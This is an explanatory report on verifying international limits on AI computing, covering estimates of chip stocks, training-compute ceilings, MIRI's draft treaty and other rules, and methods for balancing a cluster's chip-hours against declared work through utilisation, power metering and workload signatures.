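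China's stock is harder to estimate. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, gives two estimates. One writer added up shipments, smuggling, domestic production and rented foreign capacity and got 2.7 million H100-equivalents. Another estimated how much computing China's AI services need and got 2.8 million. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the second estimate assumes that 20% of the installed chips are working at a given moment. The plausible range is 10% to 30%, which gives estimates from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million.

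A count of the chips on a country's territory also leaves out the computing power it rents from abroad. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, which draws on customs records, attributes 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 to the United States and about 10% to China. But ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that China gets two-fifths of its AI computing power by renting from foreign clouds.

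### Chips that are not yet running, have failed or have retired

More AI chips have been sold than are in use. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled during 2025. If growth was steady, about a quarter of all the computing power sold by the end of the year was sold in its last three months. A three-month delay between delivery and first use would leave that quarter idle, and a six-month delay would leave about 42% idle.

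Failures take chips out of service more slowly. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff physically replaced about 0.45% a year. The rate could be higher in commercial clusters, which may use their chips more heavily. At 0.45%, 22,500 of 5 million chips would fail each year. If an operator with that many chips reported that 1% had failed, it could remove 27,500 working chips from the inventory each year as scrap. Inspectors would need to see the dead chips, or their destruction, before deleting them from the list.

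Epoch AI doesn't deduct retired chips from its totals, which makes little difference while the stock grows so fast. Chips probably last three to six years, and if the stock triples every year, those more than three years old provide less than 4% of the total. If an agreement stopped the growth, old chips would become a much larger share, and inspectors would have to know which ones still worked.

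### From a count to a ceiling

Multiplying the number of chips in an inventory by their peak rate, utilisation and running time gives a limit on the computation available for training. An H100 has a peak rate of 990 TFLOP/s (9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s) with 16-bit numbers, so at 40% utilisation it performs about 1.25 × 10²² FLOP in a year.

100,000 H100s have a combined rate of about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. They would reach 10²⁶ FLOP, a training threshold in several laws, in about 29 days, and could do so about 12 times a year. Colossus 1, the largest data centre known to Epoch AI in September 2024, had the computing power of 100,000 H100s, and the record has since doubled every seven months. OpenAI's estimated 1.74 million H100-equivalents could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 40 hours.

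A much smaller stock of sixteen H100s fills two ordinary servers and costs somewhat more than half a million dollars at the listed prices Epoch AI collected. At the same utilisation, these chips perform about 2 × 10²³ FLOP a year, so they would need five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, a limit in proposals to halt the development of more powerful AI. By then some of the chips would probably have worn out.

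If a verifier knows that a company has only 16 H100s, it knows almost everything it needs to about the company's ability to train a large model. Those chips would take about 500 years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, and no change in scheduling or programming could bring that within a human lifetime. But knowing that a company has 100,000 chips, or a million, rules out very little.

These ceilings are calculated as if all of an actor's chips formed one machine, but slow links between sites waste some of the chips' capacity. Scher and Thiergart expect slow links to become less of an obstacle, and warn that sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large run. It is therefore safer to assume that every chip in the inventory can contribute.

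### What a small error can hide

The five leading AI developers were using a total of about 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's central estimates. If an agreement covered 5 million H100-equivalents and inspectors accounted for 98% of them, the missing 2% would be 100,000, enough for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP every month.

Inspectors can also start from the run they want to rule out and calculate how many chips it would need. Performing 10²⁶ FLOP in a year takes 8,000 H100s at 40% utilisation. To rule out one such hidden run a year, inspectors would have to account for all but 0.16% of the 5 million. For a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, they could leave only 80 chips unaccounted for.

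Estimates from revenue and prices are far less accurate than this. An error of 15%, the size of the gap in Epoch AI's Blackwell figure, would be 750,000 H100-equivalents. A government can use such estimates to judge roughly how powerful a country or company is, but not to establish that nobody has set aside enough chips for a secret run.

Counting chips one by one can be more accurate, because the error doesn't have to grow with the total the way it does for the plutonium at Rokkasho. The difficulty is with chips that were already in circulation before the list began, or that left the factory under a false customer name. If 100,000 chips were never listed, inspectors could account for every listed chip and still miss 2% of the stock.

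### What moves the ceiling

The ceiling for a given inventory depends on assumptions about how the operator runs the chips. For the same 100,000 H100s, the results are:

| Numbers used | Utilisation | Combined rate (FLOP/s) | Days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | Runs a year, about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 20% | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 58 | 6 |
| 16-bit | 40% | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 29 | 12 |
| 16-bit | 60% | 5.9 × 10¹⁹ | 19 | 19 |
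| 8-bit | 40% | 7.9 × 10¹⁹ | 15 | 25 |
| 8-bit | 60% | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 10 | 37 |

The choice between 8-bit and 16-bit numbers changes the estimate by a factor of two. Epoch AI uses 8-bit rates because its researchers believe large developers now commonly train with 8-bit numbers. The actual speedup is usually less than twofold, since moving data also takes time. A rule stated in FLOP must specify whether a less precise operation counts in full. The TPP measure in American export rules largely avoids this issue for hardware, since an H100 gets almost the same score at either precision.

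Utilisation matters just as much. A verifier estimating what an operator probably did might assume 40% utilisation. To estimate what the operator could have done, the verifier should assume a higher figure, since a skilled team with a strong motive to cheat may run its chips more efficiently than average. A ceiling on computation is also of little use without the period it covers.

Peak rates are also a poor guide to inference capacity. Epoch AI has developed a second measure, which estimates how many requests from AI agents a chip can serve at once, taking account of memory and links between chips. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, gives the results. By this measure the world's stock grew by a factor of 4.6 in the year to mid-2026, against 2.6 by peak rate. Nvidia's GB300 counts as eight H200s (an H100 with more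 memory), although its advantage in peak rate is far smaller. This measure is theoretical too, and in a test with the model Kimi K3 a GB300 achieved about half the calculated throughput. Even so, under a cap set in H100-equivalents, an operator could considerably increase its inference capacity by replacing old chips with new ones of the same total peak rate.

### Better algorithms on the same chips

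Developers keep finding ways to reach the same level of performance with fewer FLOP, by improving the design of the network, the training procedure and the data. As this algorithmic efficiency grows, a fixed number of chips can produce better models each year.

The most widely used estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They compared how well models released between 2012 and 2023 predicted text, and found that the computation needed for a given score halved about every eight months, an efficiency gain of about 2.8 times a year. Their 95% interval for the halving time runs from five to fourteen months, which corresponds to gains of 5.3 to 1.8 times a year.

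In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions had produced this gain by switching off individual improvements in small models and measuring the effect. These improvements, together with those described in other studies, explained less than a hundredfold gain over the whole period, or about 1.5 times a year, while the earlier estimate implied about 22,000 times. Most of the gap came from the move to the transformer, the design behind current language models, whose advantage over its predecessor grows with the size of the training run.

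The two results are therefore less contradictory than they seem, because no single yearly rate applies at every scale. The estimates also depend on how performance is measured. Measuring how well a model predicts text misses much of what developers now do after the main training run, such as teaching it to reason through problems or use tools, so useful abilities could be improving faster than estimated. If progress depends on scale, an actor with few chips may benefit less than one with many, which would make a cap on small stocks more durable. That inference is tentative, since even 10²⁴ FLOP is far more than Gundlach and colleagues used in their experiments.

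Either rate of progress greatly increases what a frozen stock of chips can train. A model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would take five years to train on 16 H100s. After three years of progress, the same chips could train an equally good model in about 83 days if the rate were 2.8 times a year, or about 18 months if it were 1.5 times. A cluster of 100,000 H100s now takes 29 days to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. After the same three years, it could match the result in between one and nine days, depending on the rate.

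Freezing the stock might slow this progress, because research uses chips too. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's computing for research and development in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. Past rates of progress come from a period when researchers' hardware grew every year, and nobody knows how much progress would continue without that growth.

Scher and Thiergart list algorithmic progress among the core difficulties of verification, and Baker suggests adjusting thresholds as the computation needed for dangerous models falls. To keep the best achievable model from improving, an ownership cap would have to fall by about 64% a year if algorithmic efficiency grows 2.8 times a year, and by a third if it grows 1.5 times. A ban on new chips would achieve the slower of these reductions only if a third of existing chips wore out every year, roughly equivalent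 to a three-year lifespan.

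## Which rules a chip count can verify, and what it leaves unknown

A chip count is better suited to verifying an ownership cap than any other rule, because compliance with the cap doesn't depend on what the chips did. Under a cap of 10,000 H100s, an operator that owns 9,000 complies whether it trains new models, serves customers or leaves every chip switched off.

Most of the limits that governments have put into law apply to training rather than hardware, and some proposals combine the two. One is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out how the United States and China could lead a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans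 at all cognitive tasks.

The table sorts real and proposed rules by what a verifier would have to know.

| Kind of rule | Examples | What the verifier has to know | What a chip count contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership cap | Proposals only | Everything the actor holds | Nearly everything, if no chips are missing |
| Register of large clusters | US Executive Order 14110 (10²⁰ FLOP/s, revoked); MIRI's draft treaty (16 H100-equivalents) | Every cluster above the limit | Nearly everything, if no clusters are missing |
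| Limit on rented capacity | US remote-access rule of November 2026 | Who rents chips, and how many | The capacity, but not the customer |
| Shutdown | MIRI's draft treaty, for chips whose use inspectors can't verify | All holdings, and that the chips are off | A list of the chips that should be off |
| Limited links between groups of chips | Several treaty proposals | All holdings, and that the links stay limited | The number of chips in each group |
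| Training threshold | Executive Order 14110 (10²⁶ FLOP, revoked); EU AI Act (10²⁵); California's SB 53 (10²⁶); MIRI's draft treaty (10²⁴) | The computation in each training run | An upper limit |
| Duty to do certain work | A rule that companies must run the model they advertise, not a cheaper one | That the work took place as declared | Almost nothing |
| Ban on certain research | MIRI's draft treaty | The content of the work | Almost nothing |

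### Complete lists of holdings

The hard part of verifying a cap or a register is showing that the list of chips is complete. *How to Catch a GPU* describes how much of the stock can be traced through public sources. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers sites that house 15% of an estimated 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Owners are easier to trace than locations, and Epoch AI linked 15.7 million of the chips to particular companies. It attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners.

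Inspectors with legal powers would find many more sites, since the catalogue covers only large ones. But with the present figures, a verifier could check fairly well whether a company like Microsoft had kept to a cap and still not know whether some unknown owner had exceeded it. Barnett (2026) adds in *The Closing Window* that governments expecting a ban might build up secret stocks before it starts.

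The difficulty depends on the size of cluster the rule covers. Scher and colleagues consider clusters of 100,000 chips easy to find, and clusters of 10,000 probably easy too. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect those of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. These are judgements, not test results, although *How to Catch a GPU* puts the limit of reliable satellite detection at a similar level, about 10 megawatts or 10,000 H100s.

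A cap also has to cover rented chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their hardware, so a cap on the chips they own would hardly affect them. To check a cap that includes rented chips, the verifier needs the cloud companies' contracts as well as an inventory of the chips in their buildings.

### Switching chips off

To verify a shutdown, inspectors need a complete list of chips and evidence that those chips are off. The evidence is fairly easy to get at a declared site. *How to Catch a GPU* points out that an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from a single point, and treats complete shutdown as the method that still works if every other check leaves doubt. A chip without power can't train anything, so inspectors don't have to examine code or data, but they do have to keep watching in case the operator restores the power.

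Barnett regards powering off chips as a last resort, since it also ends the permitted work on them. Baker and colleagues would keep it for emergencies. If inspectors suspected a serious violation, they could demand that the operator turn off some or all of its clusters while they investigated. This would stop any violation on the declared chips, but not on secret ones.

### Limiting the links between chips

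Verifiers could also let chips run but restrict how they communicate. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a group of 128 chips with fast links to each other and a very slow connection to everything else. The slow connection could carry the text that customers send and receive, but not the much larger amounts of data that groups exchange when they train a model together.

Training a model across several groups can require sending far more data than serving it to customers. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, according to Barnett. Suppose that several groups train a model of this size together, each with an outside connection of one gigabit per second. They have to exchange adjustments to the weights, and sending a full set as large as the model would take more than two hours. Ten thousand rounds of this would take two and a half years. If one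 group instead served customers and produced 100,000 words a second, at about six bytes a word, it would use half a per cent of the same connection.

Developers can spread training over several sites, and as their methods improve, a connection that is too slow for this today may become fast enough.

The limit also doesn't stop a group from training a model by itself. At 40% utilisation, 128 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year. They would need more than 60 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, but less than eight months to reach 10²⁴, the threshold at which MIRI's draft bans training. The permitted group size therefore has to match the training threshold.

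If it does, inspectors have much less reason to ask what each group is doing. They would have to check the cabling and make sure nobody changed it, but Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could do this without seeing any code. Baker and colleagues suggest that once an operator has locked some of its chips into groups that are impractical for training, a verifier could concentrate on the others. Five of the eight treaty proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* compares include limits on bandwidth or delay.

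### Training thresholds in law

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required companies to report any computing cluster with a peak capacity above 10²⁰ FLOP/s and any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

About 100,000 H100s have a peak rate of 10²⁰ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, they would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days. A cluster half as large could complete the same run in 58 days, but its owner would not have had to report the cluster. The government would have learned of the run only if the developer had reported it.

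The European and Californian thresholds apply to training alone. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and its developer then has extra duties. California's SB 53 covers developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) notes that the largest of these developers must describe how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally. SB 53 counts later modifications towards the total, so a model can cross the threshold in several stages, on different hardware and in different years, and an inventory of any one cluster would be a poor guide to that total.

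Both laws depend mainly on what developers report, and neither relies on inspectors who count chips. Reporting can work where a regulator can demand documents and impose penalties. Barnett accepts that comprehensive monitoring of training may not suit rules based on company reports. He is concerned with agreements between rival states, which need much stronger assurance.

Even so, a chip count can rule out violations by small operators. At 40% utilisation, it takes about 800 H100s to reach the European threshold within a year, so a company with access to only 100 can't have crossed it in that time.

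### MIRI's draft treaty

The draft treaty starts with a register of every cluster that has more computing power or more memory than 16 H100s. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in the same building would qualify. Very few individuals own a cluster that large.

Each country would have 120 days to bring all such clusters into declared sites and to list their locations, chip types, quantities, links and, where available, serial numbers. It would update the list at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until officials certified their destruction.

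Scher and colleagues also consider registering clusters in stages. Countries might have 10 days to declare those with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents, then another 30 days for those with more than 10,000. This schedule would match how quickly intelligence agencies could find the clusters, but it would give a cheating government more time to hide the smaller ones.

Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. They are responding to the objection that tracking new chips should be enough because old ones will soon be a small share of the total. A hidden stock of 100,000 H100s can train the same models however many new chips other people register.

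The draft limits training as follows:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model older than the treaty | Banned |

The last row covers models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and published the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues don't think anyone could stop people from running those models, but they think inspectors could prevent large modifications.

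The limit of 16 H100s connects the register to the training rules. Assuming 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation, Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. With 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation, reaching 10²⁴ FLOP would take five years. The draft counts 8-bit operations in full, so an operator can't double its allowance by using less precise numbers.

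An unregistered cluster could therefore exceed the lower threshold in about a week without appearing in any inventory. Reaching the banned level would take it years, so a secret run of that size on the same hardware is fairly impractical. The register helps much less with registered clusters. A declared site with 100,000 H100s could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours, even at 40% utilisation and with 16-bit numbers.

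For this reason, the draft requires continuous checks on how registered chips are used, through methods including inspectors, cameras, power measurements and rerunning declared work. Where these leave too much doubt, the operator must switch the chips off, and inspectors must confirm that they stay off. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that international proposals generally depend on tools that aren't yet good enough for this purpose, such as metering on the chip and cryptographic proof that training followed the rules. MIRI's draft could start without them because inspectors would have physical access to the chips. But the less inspectors could establish about how chips were used, the more chips doing permitted work would have to be switched off.

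Better algorithms would gradually undermine the register by shrinking the largest cluster that a treaty can safely leave unmonitored. Barnett cites estimates of yearly improvement ranging from threefold to sixtyfold. Even at threefold, the rate that Scher and colleagues assume, a limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about five after one year and to less than one after three. Inspectors would have little chance of finding every cluster of that size, so the draft also bans research that would make training much more efficient. Verifying that ban depends on methods such as whistleblower programmes and interviews with researchers.

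### What an inventory leaves out

An inventory doesn't show how a company divides its computation between training, experiments and inference. Chan and colleagues want developers to report this division under seven headings, from initial training to running models for customers. They expect that companies already track it closely, since large training runs take months of planning. But the figures would show competitors how much computing power a company has and how productive its research is. In 2024, many developers stopped disclosing even the computation they used for initial training.

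The best public evidence is still Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which final training runs used only a minority of the computing for research and development. The estimate covers one company, and the shares may have changed a lot since. Chan and colleagues expect companies to use more of their computing for internal inference as AI systems take over research tasks. If so, even an accurate split between training and inference would become less informative, because some of the inference would help develop the next model.

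A small difference in how a company splits its compute between its largest training run and other uses can determine whether it crosses a threshold. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s perform about 1.25 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year. A company that uses 5% of that on its largest training run stays below California's threshold, but using 10% would put it above.

Inspectors also can't tell from an inventory when a training run begins. Under the 90-day schedule in MIRI's draft, a company with 100,000 H100s could complete three runs of 10²⁶ FLOP between two updates, and both inventories would be identical. Updating the inventory every day wouldn't help, since training doesn't change it.

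Training runs that ended before the counting began are a harder problem, because the company may still have the resulting model. Barnett doubts that a government could prove to others that it had deleted every copy, even if it had. A terabyte of weights fits on a portable drive. The first inventory under a treaty would show who had the chips to train a model, but not who had already trained one.

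A similar difficulty arises because an actor can buy, steal or download weights that it could not have produced with its own chips. Barnett estimates that a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a cluster of only a few. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold the weights of the largest openly available models, and MIRI's draft would leave a cluster of that size unregistered. Scher and colleagues accept this because they don't think the models of 2025 were dangerous enough to require control over inference. Barnett argues that if someone trained a model that dangerous, governments would have to monitor even the small clusters that could run it.

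Some research also needs very few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites a study of the algorithmic innovations behind two large models, Llama 3 from Meta and DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Researchers had developed around half of these innovations with less computing power than eight H100s, or about 10²¹ FLOP in total. Eight H100s can perform that many operations in about four days. The paper's author knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of this size.

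Ideas that succeed in small experiments often fail in large models, so researchers eventually need more chips to test them. A cap on chips would probably restrict this later testing more than the initial discovery of ideas. Nobody outside the leading companies knows how much a shortage of chips already slows their research, so it is hard to predict how much a cap would slow it.

### Caps and harmless uses

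Because so much about how chips are used is hard to learn, governments might prefer to limit the hardware itself. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes treating advanced AI chips like enriched uranium, which would mean reliably tracking where they are and keeping them away from rogue actors. It argues that governments can directly control chips, which are physical objects, but not algorithms or data.

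A cap on chips is simple to state and requires little disclosure. The operator reveals how many chips it has and where they are, but no code, training data, weights or customer records. Inspectors could start by visiting sites and checking serial numbers while engineers developed ways to check computations. The cap holds even if the operator lies about its work, because it can't perform more computation than its chips allow.

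Barnett points out that armed forces may have large numbers of AI chips in sensitive data centres, and may refuse to include them in a count. A rival that couldn't inspect those sites would have no good way of knowing whether the other side was keeping to the cap.

The main objection to a cap is that it restricts harmless work as much as dangerous work. A cap low enough to rule out a run of 10²⁶ FLOP within a year, about 8,000 H100s, would remove more than 99% of OpenAI's estimated capacity at the end of 2025, including nearly all the chips that serve customers. Baker and colleagues see a milder version of this problem in American export controls, which affect ordinary uses of chips as well as the military uses they target. If sellers could verify what foreign buyers did with the chips, American companies could perhaps earn more without giving up the controls' security aims.

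A government could set the cap much higher and accept that training would continue. This might slow the largest developers with tolerable side effects, but it wouldn't prevent any particular model. Limiting the links between groups of chips seems better for companies that mainly run existing models, because they could keep most of their capacity and lose only the ability to combine it for training. The objection would also be weaker if models became dangerous to run, because a limit on total capacity would then partly limit work that governments wanted to restrict anyway.

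Scher and colleagues considered going further and destroying existing chips, along with the means of making more. A country that later broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others time to respond. Although they want a worldwide halt, they decided that the extra time wasn't clearly worth the loss of useful AI services, since they expect inspectors to be able to track chips and verify their use. Their draft allows an operator that refuses monitoring at most 16 H100-equivalents in a cluster, while one that accepts it may run many thousands if inspectors can verify what the chips are doing.

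## Balancing a cluster's chip-hours against its declared work

A verifier who knows how many chips a site holds also knows how many chip-hours were available there. Compute accounting compares that total with the work the operator has declared. The verifier checks that the declared work took place, estimates how many chip-hours it needed, and looks at what is left over:

**unexplained chip-hours = chip-hours available − chip-hours explained by verified work**

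If the chip-hours left over after the declared work are too few for a banned training run, nobody can have carried one out on those chips. The verifier doesn't have to search for a run or know what one would look like. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) presents this as a way for a developer to prove that it hasn't carried out a banned run, by showing that none of its workloads contributed to one and that together they account for the full capacity of its data centres.

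The chip-hours that the declared work doesn't explain are the counterpart of a nuclear plant's "material unaccounted for" (MUF). Both can come from cheating or poor estimates. Unlike missing plutonium, unexplained chip-hours can't turn up in a later count.

Baker and colleagues consider computing power easier to account for than electricity, which is hard to trace from power plants to every user. AI chips also have relatively few other uses, so the verifier doesn't have to look into much unrelated activity.

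### How small the remainder has to be

A cluster of 100,000 H100s provides 876 million chip-hours in a year. At 40% utilisation, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million of them, or 8%. To rule out such a run, the verifier has to account for more than 92% of the chip-hours. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes only 7 million, so the verifier would have to account for more than 99.2%.

Balancing chip-hours against declared work gets harder as the cluster grows. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would use 80% of a year's chip-hours on a cluster of 10,000 H100s, and even rough accounting would expose that. On a cluster of a million H100s, the same run would use 0.8%. If inspectors left 5% of the chip-hours unexplained across OpenAI's estimated 1.74 million H100-equivalents, those hours would be enough for about 11 such runs a year. Inspectors at the Rokkasho reprocessing plant face the same problem with plutonium.

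Closing the balance every month helps detect an undeclared run if the operator does it quickly. The cluster of 100,000 H100s has 73 million chip-hours in an average month, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP at full speed would take nearly all of them. But if the operator spread the run over the year, it would take only 8% of each month's chip-hours.

Baker and colleagues don't expect counting the available chip-hours to need much new research. Cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour. Electricity meters on the power supply to each server could record when its chips are active, with seals and cameras to reveal tampering. Chips that the meters show to be off can be left out of the balance, since they did no work. Working out how many chip-hours the declared work needed is much harder, and Baker and colleagues describe three methods.

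### Starting from the declared operations

The simplest method starts from the number of operations in the declared work. A verifier can calculate this from the model, data and code, or re-run parts of the work and count. Dividing by the rate at which the chips probably worked gives the chip-hours:

**chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)**

At its peak rate with 16-bit numbers, an H100 performs about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. Suppose the operator of the 100,000 H100s ran them all year and declares 10²⁷ FLOP of work. The remainder then depends entirely on the utilisation that the verifier assumes:

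| Assumed utilisation | Chip-hours explained | Chip-hours unexplained | Runs of 10²⁶ FLOP that would fit in the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32% | 876 million | almost none | 0 |
| 35% | 802 million | 74 million | 0.9 |
| 40% | 701 million | 175 million | 2.5 |
| 50% | 561 million | 315 million | 5.6 |

Assuming 35% utilization instead of 40% changes the explained total by about 100 million chip-hours, more than a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take. An honest company that averaged 32% and a dishonest one that averaged 40% and hid two banned runs could submit identical declarations.

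The estimate therefore has to be very precise. Suppose the declared work would fill the year at 40% utilisation. If the chips actually averaged 43.2%, there would be room for a hidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP. An average of 40.3% would leave room for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

Baker and colleagues put utilisation at anywhere from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the kind of work, the hardware and the software. Large training runs are fairly predictable and commonly reach around 50%. Inference is less predictable because its utilisation depends partly on how long the questions and answers are. Scher and Thiergart explain that a model can process many words at once when it reads a question, which keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy. When it writes the answer a piece at a time, the chip is limited more by how fast it can fetch data from memory.

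Suppose the operator declares that half of the cluster's chip-hours, 438 million, go to inference. If the verifier assumes 10% utilisation but the operator has secretly reached 20%, the declared inference needs only 219 million chip-hours. The other 219 million would be enough for three runs of 10²⁶ FLOP.

A verifier can roughly estimate the best achievable utilisation from figures for similar work on similar clusters, and can get a better estimate from a theoretical model of the hardware. Baker and colleagues warn that large errors may remain. The verifier also needs the chips' correct peak rate, which a chip maker might understate to help an operator from its own country. To check it, Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the chips with known ones, or taking some apart and scanning their layers.

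### Repeated operations

Chips often perform more operations than the declared work requires. In training, a chip first calculates the model's output for a batch of examples, then works backwards to calculate how each weight should change. The backward step needs intermediate results from the forward step. Storing those results uses memory and fetching them takes time, so developers often discard some and recalculate them.

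Model FLOP are the operations the work requires, each counted once. Hardware FLOP are all the operations the chips perform, including repeats. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a training run declared at 10²⁵ FLOP for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵.

Each count has its own measure of utilisation. If the chips in that example worked at 60% of their peak rate, their hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU) was 60% and their model FLOP utilisation (MFU) was 40%. The chip-hour formula uses MFU because the operator's declaration covers only the operations the work requires.

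An operator can gain hidden capacity without getting more operations per second from its chips. If its engineers find a way to repeat fewer operations, the same training run takes fewer chip-hours. A verifier who doesn't know about the improvement will still credit the run with the old number, and the operator can use the spare chip-hours for something else. If an operator declares 10²⁷ FLOP of training and claims another 50% in repeated operations, the repeats come to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as much as five training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP.

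### Estimating operations from electricity use

A verifier can also avoid guessing the utilisation and estimate the hardware FLOP from the electricity the chips used:

**operations performed = ∫ power(t) × operations per joule(t) dt**

The formula multiplies the power at each moment by the number of operations the chips get out of each joule, then adds up the results over the period. The verifier compares this total with the operations that the declared work can explain:

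**operations explained = declared model FLOP × (HFU ÷ MFU)**

The ratio of HFU to MFU is the allowance for repeats. The verifier should set it low to prevent cheating. The strictest value, 1, gives no credit for repeats. Inference doesn't normally involve repeats, so Baker and colleagues consider the method easier to apply to inference than to training.

If each of the 100,000 H100s draws its full 700 watts all year and works at 40% of its peak rate, it performs about 5.7 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule, and the cluster performs about 1.25 × 10²⁷ FLOP over the year. An 8% error in the FLOP per joule would change the cluster's total by as much as a run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

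The figure is hard to determine because a chip uses power for arithmetic and for moving data, and also leaks some whatever it is doing. The shares depend on the work, the precision of the numbers and, to a small extent, their values. A faster clock raises power use by more than it raises the rate of operations. The weather also has an effect, and when Meta trained Llama 3, its engineers noticed that throughput varied by 1–2% with the time of day. This variation exceeds the 0.8% margin for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, although a verifier who recorded the temperature could correct for some of it.

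The same power reading can therefore fit several explanations, such as one number of operations if the chips were training and another if they were running inference. Baker and colleagues would let the operator choose an explanation and prove it by producing the results of that work. They illustrate how an operator could abuse this:

| Server | Operations if it did job A | Operations if it did job B |
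|---|---|---|
| Server 1 | 100 | 200 |
| Server 2 | 200 | 100 |

Suppose an operator says that server 1 did job A and server 2 did job B, for a total of 200 operations. In fact, it swapped the jobs so that each server did the one it does faster, and performed 400. It can produce all the results it declared and use the other 200 operations for secret work. Verifiers can prevent this by rejecting explanations in which swapping the jobs would have produced more of both, since an honest operator has little reason to waste its chips.

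A few standard power meters can cover a whole data centre, but the verifier then has to subtract the power used by cooling, networking and ordinary processors, and each subtraction adds error. Measuring every chip separately is more precise, but engineers might have to redesign the servers to fit a sensor between each chip and its power supply. Inspectors would also have to look for hidden cables and unmetered generators. The meters could take readings very often or at random times to stop operators from slowing their chips just before a reading.

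### Matching chip-hours to a physical pattern

The remaining method uses more detailed measurements. Different kinds of work produce different patterns of power use and data traffic over time, which Baker and colleagues call physical signatures. The verifier works out what pattern the declared work should produce and checks each chip-hour against it:

**chip-hours explained = chip-hours whose measured pattern matches verified declared work**

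This avoids using one uncertain utilisation figure to convert a yearly total of operations into chip-hours. Experiments have begun at both chip and facility scale. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measures the current into a chip, and *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models a whole facility.

The verifier could learn the expected pattern by running the declared work on similar chips it controls. But if the chip maker is helping the operator, those chips might contain hidden functions that falsify the comparison. A theoretical model of the work would avoid this problem but might be less accurate.

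A match shows that a chip looked as if it was doing the declared work, but not that the work needed all that time. Suppose an operator can do ten hours of declared inference in eight, with the same pattern of power use. If it can also make two hours of training look like inference, the verifier will count all ten hours as explained. Baker and colleagues don't know whether such compression is feasible and recommend testing it.

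A verifier can combine the methods. If an operator finds a trick that raises its utilisation above the assumed level, the trick may also change the pattern of power use and so be detected. For training, though, the strictest forms of the two calculations based on operations make conflicting assumptions. One assumes that the operator reached the best possible MFU, and the other that the chips repeated no computation, but the fastest way to train usually involves some repetition.

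The balance also becomes easier if it leaves out chips that are in groups whose outside links are too slow for large training runs. Scher and Thiergart point out that it doesn't matter how efficiently such groups work or whether their declarations are complete. Suppose 60,000 of the 100,000 H100s are in such groups, each too small to carry out a banned run alone. The verifier then has to account for only the 350 million chip-hours of the other 40,000. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 20% of those chip-hours, instead of 8% of the whole cluster's, and so would be much harder to hide in an estimation error.

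### When an honest operator can't explain its hours

To avoid missing a violation, the verifier should assume that the operator is very efficient, but many honest operators aren't. Suppose a company runs its 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation all year and declares everything it does, while the verifier assumes 50%. The declared work will account for only 701 million of the 876 million chip-hours. The other 175 million will seem to be spare, enough for two and a half runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at the company's actual utilisation.

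Some companies also have good reasons to use their chips inefficiently. A chip that serves many customers at once performs more operations per second, but each customer may wait longer for an answer. A company that sells fast answers will therefore have lower utilisation. Baker and colleagues suggest that customers could confirm how fast the service is, which would give the verifier a reason to accept the lower figure.

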